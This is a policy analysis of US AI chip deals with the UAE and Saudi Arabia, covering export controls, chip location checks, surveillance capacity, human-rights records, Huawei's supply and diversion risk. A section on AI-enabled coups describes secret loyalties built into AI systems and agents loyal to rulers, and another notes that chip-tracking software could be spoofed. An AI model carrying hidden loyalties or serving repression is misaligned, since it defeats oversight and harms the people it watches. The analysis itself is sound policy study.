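The RAND Corporation grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5, with the top levels meant to withstand state attackers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no company had yet reached even SL3, the level needed to stop most criminal groups and insiders. He thought companies would need their own governments' help to reach the highest levels. A host government is especially hard to defend against because it also controls the building.

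Brookings proposes deciding which kinds of work can go to which countries. Models can be trained far from their users, but they respond faster when they run nearby. A developer could train its models in the United States and answer Gulf customers' questions from servers in Abu Dhabi. But those servers would need the models' weights too. The safest version of the proposal would keep the newest models out of the Gulf, which would disappoint customers who are paying for the best.

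### Proposals for stronger control

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported AI chips to include a way of showing whether anyone has diverted them. In one design, a trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. That is enough to show that a chip sent to Abu Dhabi is not in China.

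The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, calls the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* reported that in early December congressional leaders cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence act.

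The method has to be hard to fake. Patel and colleagues warn that someone with physical access to a chip could make ordinary tracking software report a false location, so they also want inspections. Under the March 2026 text, the Commerce Department could choose inspections instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls these inspections "periodic" and does not require surprise visits. An operator with advance notice could hide a problem.

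Location checks would do little about a seizure or misuse by the host, because the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi.

Washington could revive the AI Diffusion Rule's limit on American cloud companies, under which each could place no more than 7% of its compute in any one middle-group country. This would prevent any company from depending heavily on one host. Opponents object that caps send customers to other suppliers and insult friendly governments.

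A percentage cap also allows a large total. The five biggest American owners have about 71% of the world's AI compute. If each put 7% of its compute in the UAE, the country would host about 5% of the world total, as much as the full first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. A limit per country would control the total better. Chavez instead suggests special monitoring for very large sites. He worries that an operator could start with 100,000 licensed chips and keep adding a few thousand at a time, until the site was far larger than anything American officials had reviewed.

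Washington could supply chips only for agreed purposes. Chavez proposes considering the intended use, including any role in mass surveillance or military work, when deciding who gets access. Where local courts and regulators cannot provide credible oversight, he would require direct contractual control and monitoring while the systems run. The US could attach some of these conditions to an existing programme that lets approved foreign data centres import chips more easily if they meet security standards. Transformer reported that Washington might also ask for site reviews and commitments from host governments. Chavez found no Gulf company in the programme as of October 2025.

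Belfield goes further and proposes an international agreement under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. He acknowledges that building such institutions could take decades.

The main objection to conditions on use is that someone has to monitor customers. Governments may refuse to let foreigners inspect sensitive work, and companies want to protect their secrets. Belfield describes a less intrusive method, in which an auditor sends randomly chosen chips a problem to solve. A late answer suggests that a chip is busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor never sees the customer's data. This could help enforce a limit on training, but it would not show whether a ministry uses a finished model to answer letters or to spy on people's mail.

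## Would the deals strengthen rulers who cannot be voted out?

The deals probably add little to the surveillance that the Emirati and Saudi governments already practise, because it needs few advanced chips. The deals could strengthen the two countries' rulers much more if AI systems become able to do the work of officials, soldiers and foreign employees, whose cooperation the rulers still need.

The critics' argument has four premises:

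1. The deals give the rulers computing power that they can direct.
2. Governments can turn computing power into power over people, through surveillance, policing, war and administration.
3. Rulers who can replace people with AI need less consent from those people.
4. The deals supply something that the rulers could not have obtained otherwise.

All four have to hold for the same use of AI. If a government needs only a few thousand chips to read its residents' messages, and could have bought them anyway, the deals did not give it that ability.

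### Who applies the argument to the Gulf

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and competes with OpenAI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that there is a limit to how repressive autocracies can be today, because they need people to carry out their orders and some people refuse. He argues that AI systems that obeyed every order would remove that limit. The tools he fears most are fully autonomous weapons, surveillance that searches a whole country's communications for disloyalty, propaganda tailored to each person, and AI that advises rulers on strategy.

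He also ranks the actors that worry him. The Chinese Communist Party comes first and democracies with leading AI industries second. "Non-democratic countries with large datacenters" are third, ahead of AI companies. He does not name the Gulf states there, but he means data centres that companies from democracies help to build, and the Abu Dhabi campus is one. "These governments could in principle expropriate the datacenters", he writes, and use the AI inside "for their own ends".

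Amodei treats this as a lesser danger because most of these countries have no company that develops leading models, so they could run advanced AI but not improve on it. In a footnote, he accepts that data centers there might help democracies compete with China and says they "don't pose much risk unless they are very large", in which case "caution is warranted". He was blunter in a July 2025 staff memo, quoted in *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*, where he complained that rival companies seemed to think "outsourcing our largest 5 GW training runs to UAE/Saudi is fine".

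By June 2026, Amodei had proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that democracies form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Countries that are "less naturally aligned" could join if they met its standards, which would include rejecting AI-powered repression and adopting safeguards against it. Washington gave the UAE its current access to chips without publishing any such condition.

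Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment made a similar case that month. They want the United States to work with the Gulf states without relying on them too heavily, partly because of what they call "a desire to use AI for surveillance and social control". Toukan (2025), in *The Gulf’s AI Rise and the Risk of Entrenching Authoritarianism*, places the deals in the context of two decades of democratic decline and thinks the United States is now contributing to it. Inkstick's *As Trump Embraces AI in the UAE, Human Rights Fall* accuses Trump of discarding human-rights concerns to tie the monarchies to Washington.

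These writers describe a risk, and no public evidence so far shows a Gulf government using chips from the 2025 deals against its critics. However, few of those chips had arrived before the spring of 2026.

### How much computing power can the rulers direct?

Gulf rulers can direct a small part of the computing power publicised in the headlines. Washington cleared G42 and Humain in November 2025 to buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips each, and since July 2026 Emirati ministries and armed forces have been able to import chips without a licence. Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser and the chair of G42, holds much of this authority in his country. According to *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, he also controls $1.5 trillion in sovereign wealth funds and is reportedly a "true believer" that AI will soon match or exceed humans at every task.

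Defenders of the deals reply that most of the capacity is meant for users other than the Gulf's rulers. American companies were to receive four fifths of the UAE's reported chip quota, and *Can the Gulf really become an AI superpower?* predicts that most of the region's data-centre business will come from American companies such as OpenAI. The Carnegie researchers also note that a locally installed model soon falls behind without updates from its developer.

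American operators are common well beyond the Gulf. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. The companies' role gives the US government a way to regulate chips after they leave the country. Yew and colleagues describe how companies sell "sovereign" AI that can leave the governments buying it dependent on the seller.

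This reply works well against the claim that Abu Dhabi's rulers are about to command 5 GW. It does much less to show that they will lack the chips for repression, because mass surveillance does not take many. A rough calculation for the UAE, which has about 11 million residents, gives an idea of the scale:

- Suppose the state recorded an hour of speech from every resident every day, 11 million hours in all. A modern AI chip that transcribes speech 200 times faster than people talk can process 4,800 hours a day, so the job would take about 2,300 chips.
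- An hour of talk comes to roughly 12,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Reading all the transcripts would mean processing about 1.5 million tokens a second. At 10,000 tokens a second per chip, that takes another 150.

The total is about 2,500 chips drawing 5 MW, or 7% of what Washington let G42 buy in November 2025. Saudi Arabia has about three times as many people and would need perhaps 7,500. A more careful model would process the recordings more slowly, and the state would still have to collect them, but even if the estimate is ten times too low, the UAE would need fewer chips than G42 is allowed to buy. Reserving most of the campus for foreign customers therefore does not protect Emirati residents from surveillance.

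### Does surveillance with AI work?

The best evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined news records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government procurement contracts. It found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it, in the three months after unrest in their area.

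It is harder to show that the purchases reduced unrest, because governments buy more surveillance where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make the technology look useless or even harmful. The researchers instead used changes in the weather, which affects how much people protest but is outside officials' control. Weather that usually favours protest led to less additional unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. Companies that won government contracts also produced about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for commercial customers.

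So AI surveillance can reduce open protest in an autocracy, and the state's orders can strengthen the industry that supplies it. But the contracts show only what officials bought, not how police used it. The result is also hard to apply to the Gulf. Both monarchies ban or tightly restrict demonstrations, so they have much less public protest for surveillance to reduce. A Gulf government would gain more from finding critics before they organise, and the Chinese study did not measure that.

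The systems in the study date from the 2010s, when Chinese cities matched faces with far less computing power than a current language model uses.

### What have the two governments done to their critics?

The Emirati and Saudi governments have repeatedly punished critics based on digital surveillance or online speech. Most of the documented cases involved little AI.

Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human-rights activist, received text messages in August 2016 with links that promised secrets about tortured prisoners. He forwarded them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which found that the links would have installed Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Emirati police arrested him the next year, and in 2018 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for insulting the state and its leaders online. In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 43 people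 to life in prison in a mass trial of activists and dissidents. The government said they had run a terrorist organisation. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International called the trial unfair.

In 2019 Reuters described Project Raven, in which former American intelligence officers helped the UAE hack the phones of activists, journalists and foreign officials. Three of the former officers agreed in 2021 to pay nearly $1.7 million to resolve American criminal charges. Anwar Gargash, then an Emirati minister, acknowledged that the country had a "cyber capability" but said it did not target Americans or friendly countries. After a group of news organisations investigated the Pegasus spyware in 2021, the Emirati foreign ministry called claims that the UAE had spied on journalists categorically false. A British court found that same year that agents of the ruler of Dubai had used Pegasus against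 his former wife and her lawyers, which he denied.

The New York Times reported in December 2019 that ToTok, a messaging app popular in the UAE, was a tool for Emirati intelligence. The Associated Press then found company filings that listed G42 as the app's only shareholder. ToTok's makers denied that it spied on anyone.

Saudi Arabia recruited people inside Twitter. In 2022, an American jury convicted one former employee of acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors said another, who fled to Saudi Arabia, had looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts. Citizen Lab linked a Pegasus spyware infection on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident in Canada, to a Saudi operator. Abdulaziz was in close contact with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents killed in Istanbul in October 2018. American intelligence concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had approved an operation to capture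 or kill Khashoggi. The Saudi government rejected that finding, and the crown prince has denied ordering the killing.

Saudi courts have also given severe sentences to people with small online audiences. In 2023 a court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death for posts on X and YouTube. His two anonymous accounts had about ten followers in total. The crown prince told Fox News that he was ashamed of the sentence and blamed bad laws. In 2024 another court replaced it with 30 years in prison. Cheap automated reading would make it practical to monitor accounts this small, which a human censor would rarely check.

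### Sudan and Yemen

Critics also cite how the two states have acted abroad. In Sudan's civil war, which began in April 2023, the army is fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that the United States accused of genocide in January 2025. In January 2024, a panel of experts reporting to the UN Security Council said there was credible evidence that the UAE was sending the RSF weapons through Chad several times a week. The UAE denies arming either side and says its flights to Chad carried humanitarian aid. Sudan sued the UAE at the International Court of Justice, which dismissed the case in May 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the evidence.

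Saudi Arabia led the coalition that bombed Yemen from 2015 to 2022. The Yemen Data Project counted nearly 9,000 civilian deaths from the air raids. The coalition said it aimed at military targets and investigated mistakes.

Both wars bear on the argument because no voter could punish the leaders who made these decisions, and because the Emirati armed forces can now import AI chips themselves. Neither war depended on data centres, but an army could use the chips to pick targets from drone footage or to steer large numbers of drones. There is no public information on what the Emirati forces have bought or how they plan to use it.

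### How do Gulf governments use AI now?

Police in the Gulf were using AI long before the deals. Dubai's police began linking cameras to facial recognition in 2018 and credited the system with 319 arrests that year. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, which was promised up to 5,000 Nvidia chips in May 2025, analyses camera images to manage crowds of pilgrims in Mecca.

The newest uses are in administration. On 2 November 2026 Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and watched the signing of four agreements, which Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* sets out:

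| Abu Dhabi side | What OpenAI's models will do |
|---|---|
| Department of Government Enablement | Check applications for permits and certificates against regulations |
| ADNOC, the state oil company, with G42's subsidiary Inception42 | Support decisions on operations, investment and trading |
| Mubadala, with Inception42 | Analyse investments and assess risks |
| Inception42 | Spread AI through government, business and education over five years |

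The permit project converts regulations into a form that a model can apply. Staff at the emirate's food-safety authority are already testing it on food imports, using thousands of policy documents. Faisal Al Hawi, who directs the department's AI work, told The National (*OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, 2026) that complex cases that used to take a few days to a week now take minutes. Building permits, business licences and inspections are next. The model runs on chips in the UAE, and officials make the final decisions.

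Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* notes how small the single pilot is beside the emirate's aim of becoming the world's first "AI-native" government by the end of 2027. The pilot may well help people who deal with the state, since the system links each assessment to the rule behind it. An importer can more easily challenge an assessment that cites a regulation than one based on an official's mood.

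Al Hawi's plans for the workforce come closer to what worries critics. He wants a workforce of "human plus agents", meaning people working with AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. His department has about 1,200 employees, and he says agents would give it the capability of a vastly larger staff while it kept its core workforce. This is harmless for food imports, but in a security service it would let a small group of trusted officers do work that now takes thousands of people, any of whom might leak information, resign or refuse orders.

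### Why might rulers need less consent?

Three works published in early 2025, just before the deals, set out the theory.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) start from the fact that nobody seizes or holds power alone. A leader needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to implement policy, so either group can block the leader by refusing. The paper identifies three ways AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that the rest of the state then adopts. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

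The theory is mainly about people who would overthrow a democracy. Gulf rulers already hold power, so it applies to them differently, as protection against their own circle. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two thirds of them, and popular uprisings only about a tenth. Mohammed bin Salman acted on that danger in November 2017, when he detained princes and businessmen in a Riyadh hotel and replaced the prince who commanded the National Guard. A ruler would have less to fear from his officers if AI systems watched them or did their jobs. The Carnegie researchers make the same point about armies, which autocrats need but which can become rival centres of power.

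*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process, in which people lose influence without anyone plotting it. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on people's labour. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. That reason weakens as AI takes over their work. Emirati and Saudi citizens cannot vote out their rulers, so most of their influence comes from being needed in this way. If they lost it, they would have less to fall back on than citizens of a democracy.

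Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI with oil in *The Intelligence Curse*. A government that depends on oil revenue has little need to invest in its people, and they expect governments and companies that depend on AI labour to behave the same way. They do not think this is inevitable. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and Oman's sultan spent heavily on schools and hospitals after 1970 while he was fighting a rebellion.

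In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his reply to Amodei, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that people will lose this leverage but objects to treating the loss as a problem of autocracies. He argues that "the foundations of democracy by default will stop working", because citizens everywhere will matter less to the economy and the army. If he is right, keeping chips in democracies only delays the loss. The delay could still be useful, since a democracy would start with courts, elections and a free press, and might pass laws against the worst uses.

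### What does oil tell us?

The comparison with oil is especially apt for the Gulf, and scholars have studied oil's political effects for decades. *The Rentier State* (Beblawi and Luciani, 1987) described governments that get most of their income from abroad for a resource that few of their people help produce. Such a state can hand out money instead of collecting taxes, and people who pay little tax have a weaker claim to representation.

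*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) found that among 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. Ross suggested, among other explanations, that oil states buy support with low taxes and generous spending, and that they can afford larger security forces. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as they relied more on resources. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect began only in the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and kept the profits.

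If Andersen and Ross are right, ownership is what matters, and rent from foreign data centres would do little to make Gulf rulers less dependent on their people. At a wholesale rent of about $150 per kilowatt a month, a full 5 GW campus would bring in $9 billion a year before costs. Before the 2026 war, the UAE exported roughly 2.7 million barrels of crude oil a day, worth nearly $70 billion a year at $70 a barrel. The rent would add to an income that already lets the rulers govern without much taxation. AI would change their position more by replacing workers than by bringing in rent.

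### Foreign workers who can leave

Gulf rulers' need for foreign workers is a serious restraint on repression, and it doesn't depend on the rulers' goodwill. Foreigners make up about nine in ten residents of the UAE, and they made up 42% of Saudi Arabia's population in its 2022 census. They fly the planes, run the hospitals and build the data centres. A skilled foreigner who fears arrest over a careless social media post can take a job in Singapore, and a government that frightened away enough of these workers would wreck its own plans.

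For now, AI may even strengthen the restraint on rulers, because the region would have to attract engineers from elsewhere to catch up. *Can the Gulf really become an AI superpower?* notes that the region has no company building widely used leading models and lacks a high concentration of research talent.

But the threat of leaving protects people who have somewhere better to go. A poor construction worker in debt to a recruiter has much less of this protection, and an Emirati dissident has almost none. Foreigners can prosper for years in a country that jails its own citizens for what they write. The threat of leaving therefore limits how badly the state treats useful foreigners but does little for political freedom.

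Gulf rulers have long depended on imported labour. If AI could do foreigners' jobs, that dependence would be the first to end, and this may be the change that most affects the rulers' position. Citizens' work already gives them less leverage than it does elsewhere, because many hold government jobs that are partly a way of sharing out oil money. A ruler could let AI do those jobs and keep paying the salaries. The citizens would be no poorer, but they could no longer disrupt much by refusing to work.

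The theory predicts what rulers would do if AI could replace people on a large scale. That has not happened in any country, so no one can test the theory yet.

### Has engagement brought influence?

Chavez thinks the partnerships could serve as "models for projecting democratic values" if Washington builds transparency, accountability and security into them. OpenAI described Stargate UAE as the start of a "democratically powered AI network". Computer Weekly found experts sceptical that a company could spread democratic values by supplying an autocracy.

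Engagement has already changed Gulf behaviour once, when American pressure persuaded G42 to give up its Huawei equipment. This shows that Abu Dhabi will make costly concessions for chips. American officials asked for that concession because of China, but they could have asked for one on political prisoners, or on surveillance, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done. The published terms of the Trump administration's deals contain no such condition.

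Trump has given little sign of wanting to press Gulf rulers on how they govern. In his speech in Riyadh on 13 May 2025, he criticised Westerners who lecture the region on how to live and govern. When the Saudi crown prince visited the White House on 18 November 2025, Trump said the prince "knew nothing" about Jamal Khashoggi's killing, contradicting American intelligence. The Commerce Department approved chip exports to Saudi Arabia's Humain the next day.

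Keeping a distance did not achieve much either. Joe Biden promised as a candidate in 2019 to make Saudi Arabia a pariah, and as president he at first refused to deal directly with the crown prince, but he visited him in July 2022. Weeks later a Saudi court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years in prison for her tweets. Later rulings cut the sentence, and she left prison in 2025. The case for engagement therefore depends on leverage that the United States has but has not tried to use for this purpose.

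### What do the deals add?

The argument that the deals strengthen the rulers is weakest where it assumes that they could not otherwise have had what the deals provide. They did not need the deals for nearly everything they are known to have done to their critics. They had Pegasus spyware by 2016 and facial recognition by 2018. Chinese companies also sell surveillance technology widely, and *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja et al., 2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy it from China in years of unrest.

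Even much stricter American rules would have left these rulers enough chips for mass surveillance. The Diffusion Rule's ordinary limit per country was equivalent to about 20,000 GB300s, eight times as many as it might take to read everyone's conversations in the UAE. G42 also had computing power abroad. In 2023 it opened the first of several AI supercomputers in California with the American chip company Cerebras.

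The premise is more convincing for uses that need more chips, or need them under the government's own control:

| Use | Chips needed | Available without the deals? |
|---|---|---|
| Spyware on a critic's phone | Almost none | Yes |
| Facial recognition across a city | Hundreds at most | Yes |
| Reading all residents' calls and messages in the UAE | About 2,500 | Very probably |
| AI agents for most official and security work | Possibly tens of thousands | Only in part, and with more risk of a cut-off |
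| Training a leading model | Hundreds of thousands, plus scarce researchers | No |

The row on agents is the most uncertain. Suppose one GB300 produces 2,000 tokens a second and a fast agent uses 50. Each chip would then run 40 agents, and G42's original ceiling of 35,000 chips would run 1.4 million, more than the roughly one million citizens of the UAE. The best models may need several times as much computing power, and an agent that drafts letters well may be useless for commanding a patrol. But if agents became good enough, a state could staff a very large bureaucracy with the chips that Washington has already approved.

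The rulers could rent some of that capacity from foreign cloud companies, but a security service that ran on rented agents could lose them suddenly. Running openly published models on the state's own chips removes that risk. The July 2026 exemption for Emirati ministries and armed forces, which has no limit on quantity, may therefore be the part of the deals that most directly strengthens unaccountable power, rather than the 5 GW campus that most critics write about.

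## Do the deals keep advanced AI out of China's hands?

The deals give Gulf buyers a strong reason to avoid Chinese AI chips, but Huawei could not have filled their data centres. In 2025 it offered them a few thousand older chips, and in September 2026 it said it could not even meet demand in China. American technology could still reach China through the Gulf. The easiest large-scale route would be renting computing power to Chinese companies, which Washington did not clearly restrict until November 2026.

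### The case for selling

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, has made the security case for the deals most often. According to KVIA, he expected them to help make American technology "the global standard" before competitors caught up. He said in an interview that China would love to make these deals and that Trump made them first (Fox Business, *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*). Fast Company South Africa (2025) quotes him as saying that selling chips "boxes China out of the Middle East".

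Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the Abu Dhabi campus as a way to extend American technology to a strategic partner, with guarantees against diversion. In June 2025 he told senators that allies could buy AI chips as long as approved American companies ran the data centres and the cloud services. The July 2026 export rule is looser because it allows G42 and Emirati ministries to import chips and run them themselves.

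Supporters of the deals argue that Gulf governments want AI data centres and can pay for them, so if the United States refuses to sell them chips, they will turn to Huawei, which already built much of the region's 5G mobile network. Their engineers would then learn to program Huawei's chips. Software written for Nvidia's chips must be reworked to run on Huawei's, and vice versa, so an early sale could decide what a country buys for years. American companies would lose revenue that pays for research, and the United States would lose influence over governments that host its troops.

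The revenue argument is weak while AI chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell Abu Dhabi's chips to other buyers. The rest of the case depends on whether Huawei could replace American suppliers. Just Security called the response of Chinese companies an open question when the deals were new, but there is now about eighteen months of evidence.

### How many chips could Huawei export?

Bloomberg reported in July 2025 (republished by Advisor Perspectives, 2025) that Huawei had approached buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Huawei offered each of them a few thousand Ascend 910B chips, which are about as fast as Nvidia's A100 from 2020. It kept its better chip, the 910C, for Chinese customers, but offered foreigners remote access to a system of 910Cs in China.

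None of these approaches had led to a final deal. Abu Dhabi's AI university showed no interest. The Saudi Data and AI Authority seemed more open, and one source described its talks with Huawei as advanced.

A senior American official estimated that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Chinese customers wanted more than a million. Even if all 200,000 had been 910Cs, they would have had less computing power than the 70,000 Nvidia GB300s that the United States approved for G42 and Humain that November.

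The official's estimate left out 2.9 million 910B dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside the chips, which Huawei had obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei could have turned more of these into finished chips if it had had enough memory. But exporting chips would have hurt China's own AI companies because, as the newsletter ChinaTalk points out, each chip shipped to the Gulf would be one less for China.

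By 2026 Huawei had better chips but still very few to spare. In August, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government. The bid included 1,408 chips from the new Ascend 950 series for training models, and 600 from either the 950 series or the old 910B for running them, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为投标埃及算力中心项目 据报已引起华盛顿警觉* (2026). The deal would be Huawei's first known export of Ascend chips after more than a year of trying. Washington responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026).

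The table converts these numbers into GB300s, using 16-bit speed for the older Huawei chips and 8-bit speed for the 950 series.

| Supply | Number of chips | Equivalent in GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's offer to a Gulf buyer, 2025 | about 3,000 | under 400 |
| Huawei's bid in Egypt, 2026 | 2,008 | about 400 at most |
| Huawei's estimated output for 2025 | 200,000 | about 60,000 at most |
| US ceilings for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
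| Reported yearly quota for the UAE | 500,000 | 500,000 |

In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company had no plan for a full international expansion because it could not meet demand at home. It supplies limited volumes to some countries with especially strong demand, which Xu did not name (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a single site in Inner Mongolia, about 80 times as many as in the Egyptian bid (The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*).

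Rising prices are another sign of a shortage. Huawei raised its quoted price for the 950DT chip by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $35,000), mainly because high-bandwidth memory had become expensive. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers buy much of this memory through unofficial channels, at several times the price paid elsewhere.

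The argument that the Gulf would buy from Huawei instead will probably get stronger. Huawei now expects its next chip, the 960DT, in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, and plans a new generation every year. Its memory shortage should also ease by 2028. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 not to take too much comfort from China's small chip output, because China has global ambitions.

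Other American officials drew the opposite conclusion from Huawei's small offers. They thought the United States could take its time and demand stricter security conditions, since Gulf buyers had no adequate alternative. They were right about the supply in 2025 and 2026. Kessler's warning is more relevant to 2028 and later, and is a reason to build up customers for American chips before Huawei can compete.

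But buyers of American chips can still use Chinese AI, so Chinese developers can spread their models even if Huawei exports no chips. In 2025 G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's openly published Qwen. The same year, the Saudi oil company Aramco said it was running DeepSeek's model in its own data centre.

### G42's break with its Chinese partners

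Critics reply that the Gulf states also do business with China, so American technology sold to them may end up there. Much of their evidence concerns G42, the main Emirati buyer.

G42 worked closely with Chinese companies in its early years. It ran Covid testing with the genetics company BGI and trials of a vaccine from the state-owned company Sinopharm. It also used Huawei equipment. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 could not work with both the US and China and was phasing out Chinese hardware.

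Some in Congress were not convinced. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Department that G42 still had "active relationships with blacklisted entities", including Huawei and BGI. According to Space War, G42 replied that such partnerships were normal for a global technology company and that it had been aligning its business with American partners since 2022.

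A month later G42's investment fund said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Bloomberg later reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over the fund. Lunate is also part of the business empire of Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman. G42 had therefore moved away from China, but it was not clear that its chairman had.

Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. In return, G42 agreed to use American technology instead of Chinese and to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. They also signed a binding agreement meant to assure the US and UAE governments that the technology would be secure. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the effort to replace Huawei with Microsoft "generally a positive development", according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle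 East*. In July 2024, two Republican committee chairs still asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China before the partnership went further.

More seriously, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that American intelligence agencies had obtained information in 2022 suggesting that G42 gave Huawei technology that China then used in its air-to-air missiles. The technology included flight software that helped extend the range of the PL-15 and PL-17 missiles, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China. G42 denied the claims (The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025)).

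The public cannot check this intelligence, and Middle East Eye notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. If the intelligence is accurate, G42, which is chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, helped the Chinese military, apparently in a field where no one was monitoring the number of chips. The transfer would have taken place before G42 promised to drop Huawei, so it would not show that G42 broke that promise.

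G42's break with Huawei also came when American policy was strict. G42 announced the break two months after BIS extended licensing requirements to the Gulf, while the company still needed American approval for the most advanced chips. This supports the officials who wanted to use Nvidia's dominance as leverage. It also supports Sacks in one respect, because a Gulf buyer with a realistic chance of getting American chips was willing to give up Chinese ones.

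### What Saudi Arabia has promised

Humain has pledged not to buy Huawei equipment, but the pledge covers only that company, and other Saudi institutions still work with Chinese suppliers. Huawei's cloud division has been helping the Saudi government build a large data platform, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. The Saudi Data and AI Authority could buy Huawei's Ascend chips without breaking Humain's pledge, although the US Commerce Department has warned that using them without approval may violate American export controls.

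Aramco, Humain's new part-owner, invested in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu through a venture fund in 2024. The United States put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025. Another Saudi state-backed technology fund has said it would divest from China if the United States asked.

There is little sign that the deals have pushed China out of Saudi Arabia. Warner (2026), in *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia*, describes Chinese AI, robotaxis and factories that have arrived or are on their way, and quotes a senior Saudi official who praised a "great wave" of Chinese innovation. Sacks's phrase about boxing China out may be accurate for the chips in Humain's data centres, but not for the wider Saudi technology market.

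### Shipping the chips on

The oldest American worry about selling chips to the Gulf is that they will be diverted to China. *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Sacks dismissed the idea that selling a chip to the UAE was like selling it to China. He had argued the previous July that AI chips are hard to smuggle because they are more like mainframe computers than "diamonds in a briefcase" (The National, 2025).

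He is right about the largest systems. A rack of 72 GB300s weighs well over a tonne and needs liquid cooling, and an inspector would quickly notice if one were missing. But Nvidia also sells eight-chip servers that a few people can lift into a van. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

The best-known suspected case of diversion is in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed reportedly made $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). In November 2026 BIS named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and added licence requirements for them (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The Gulf states already had licence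 requirements, so their absence from the list does not mean BIS considers them safe.

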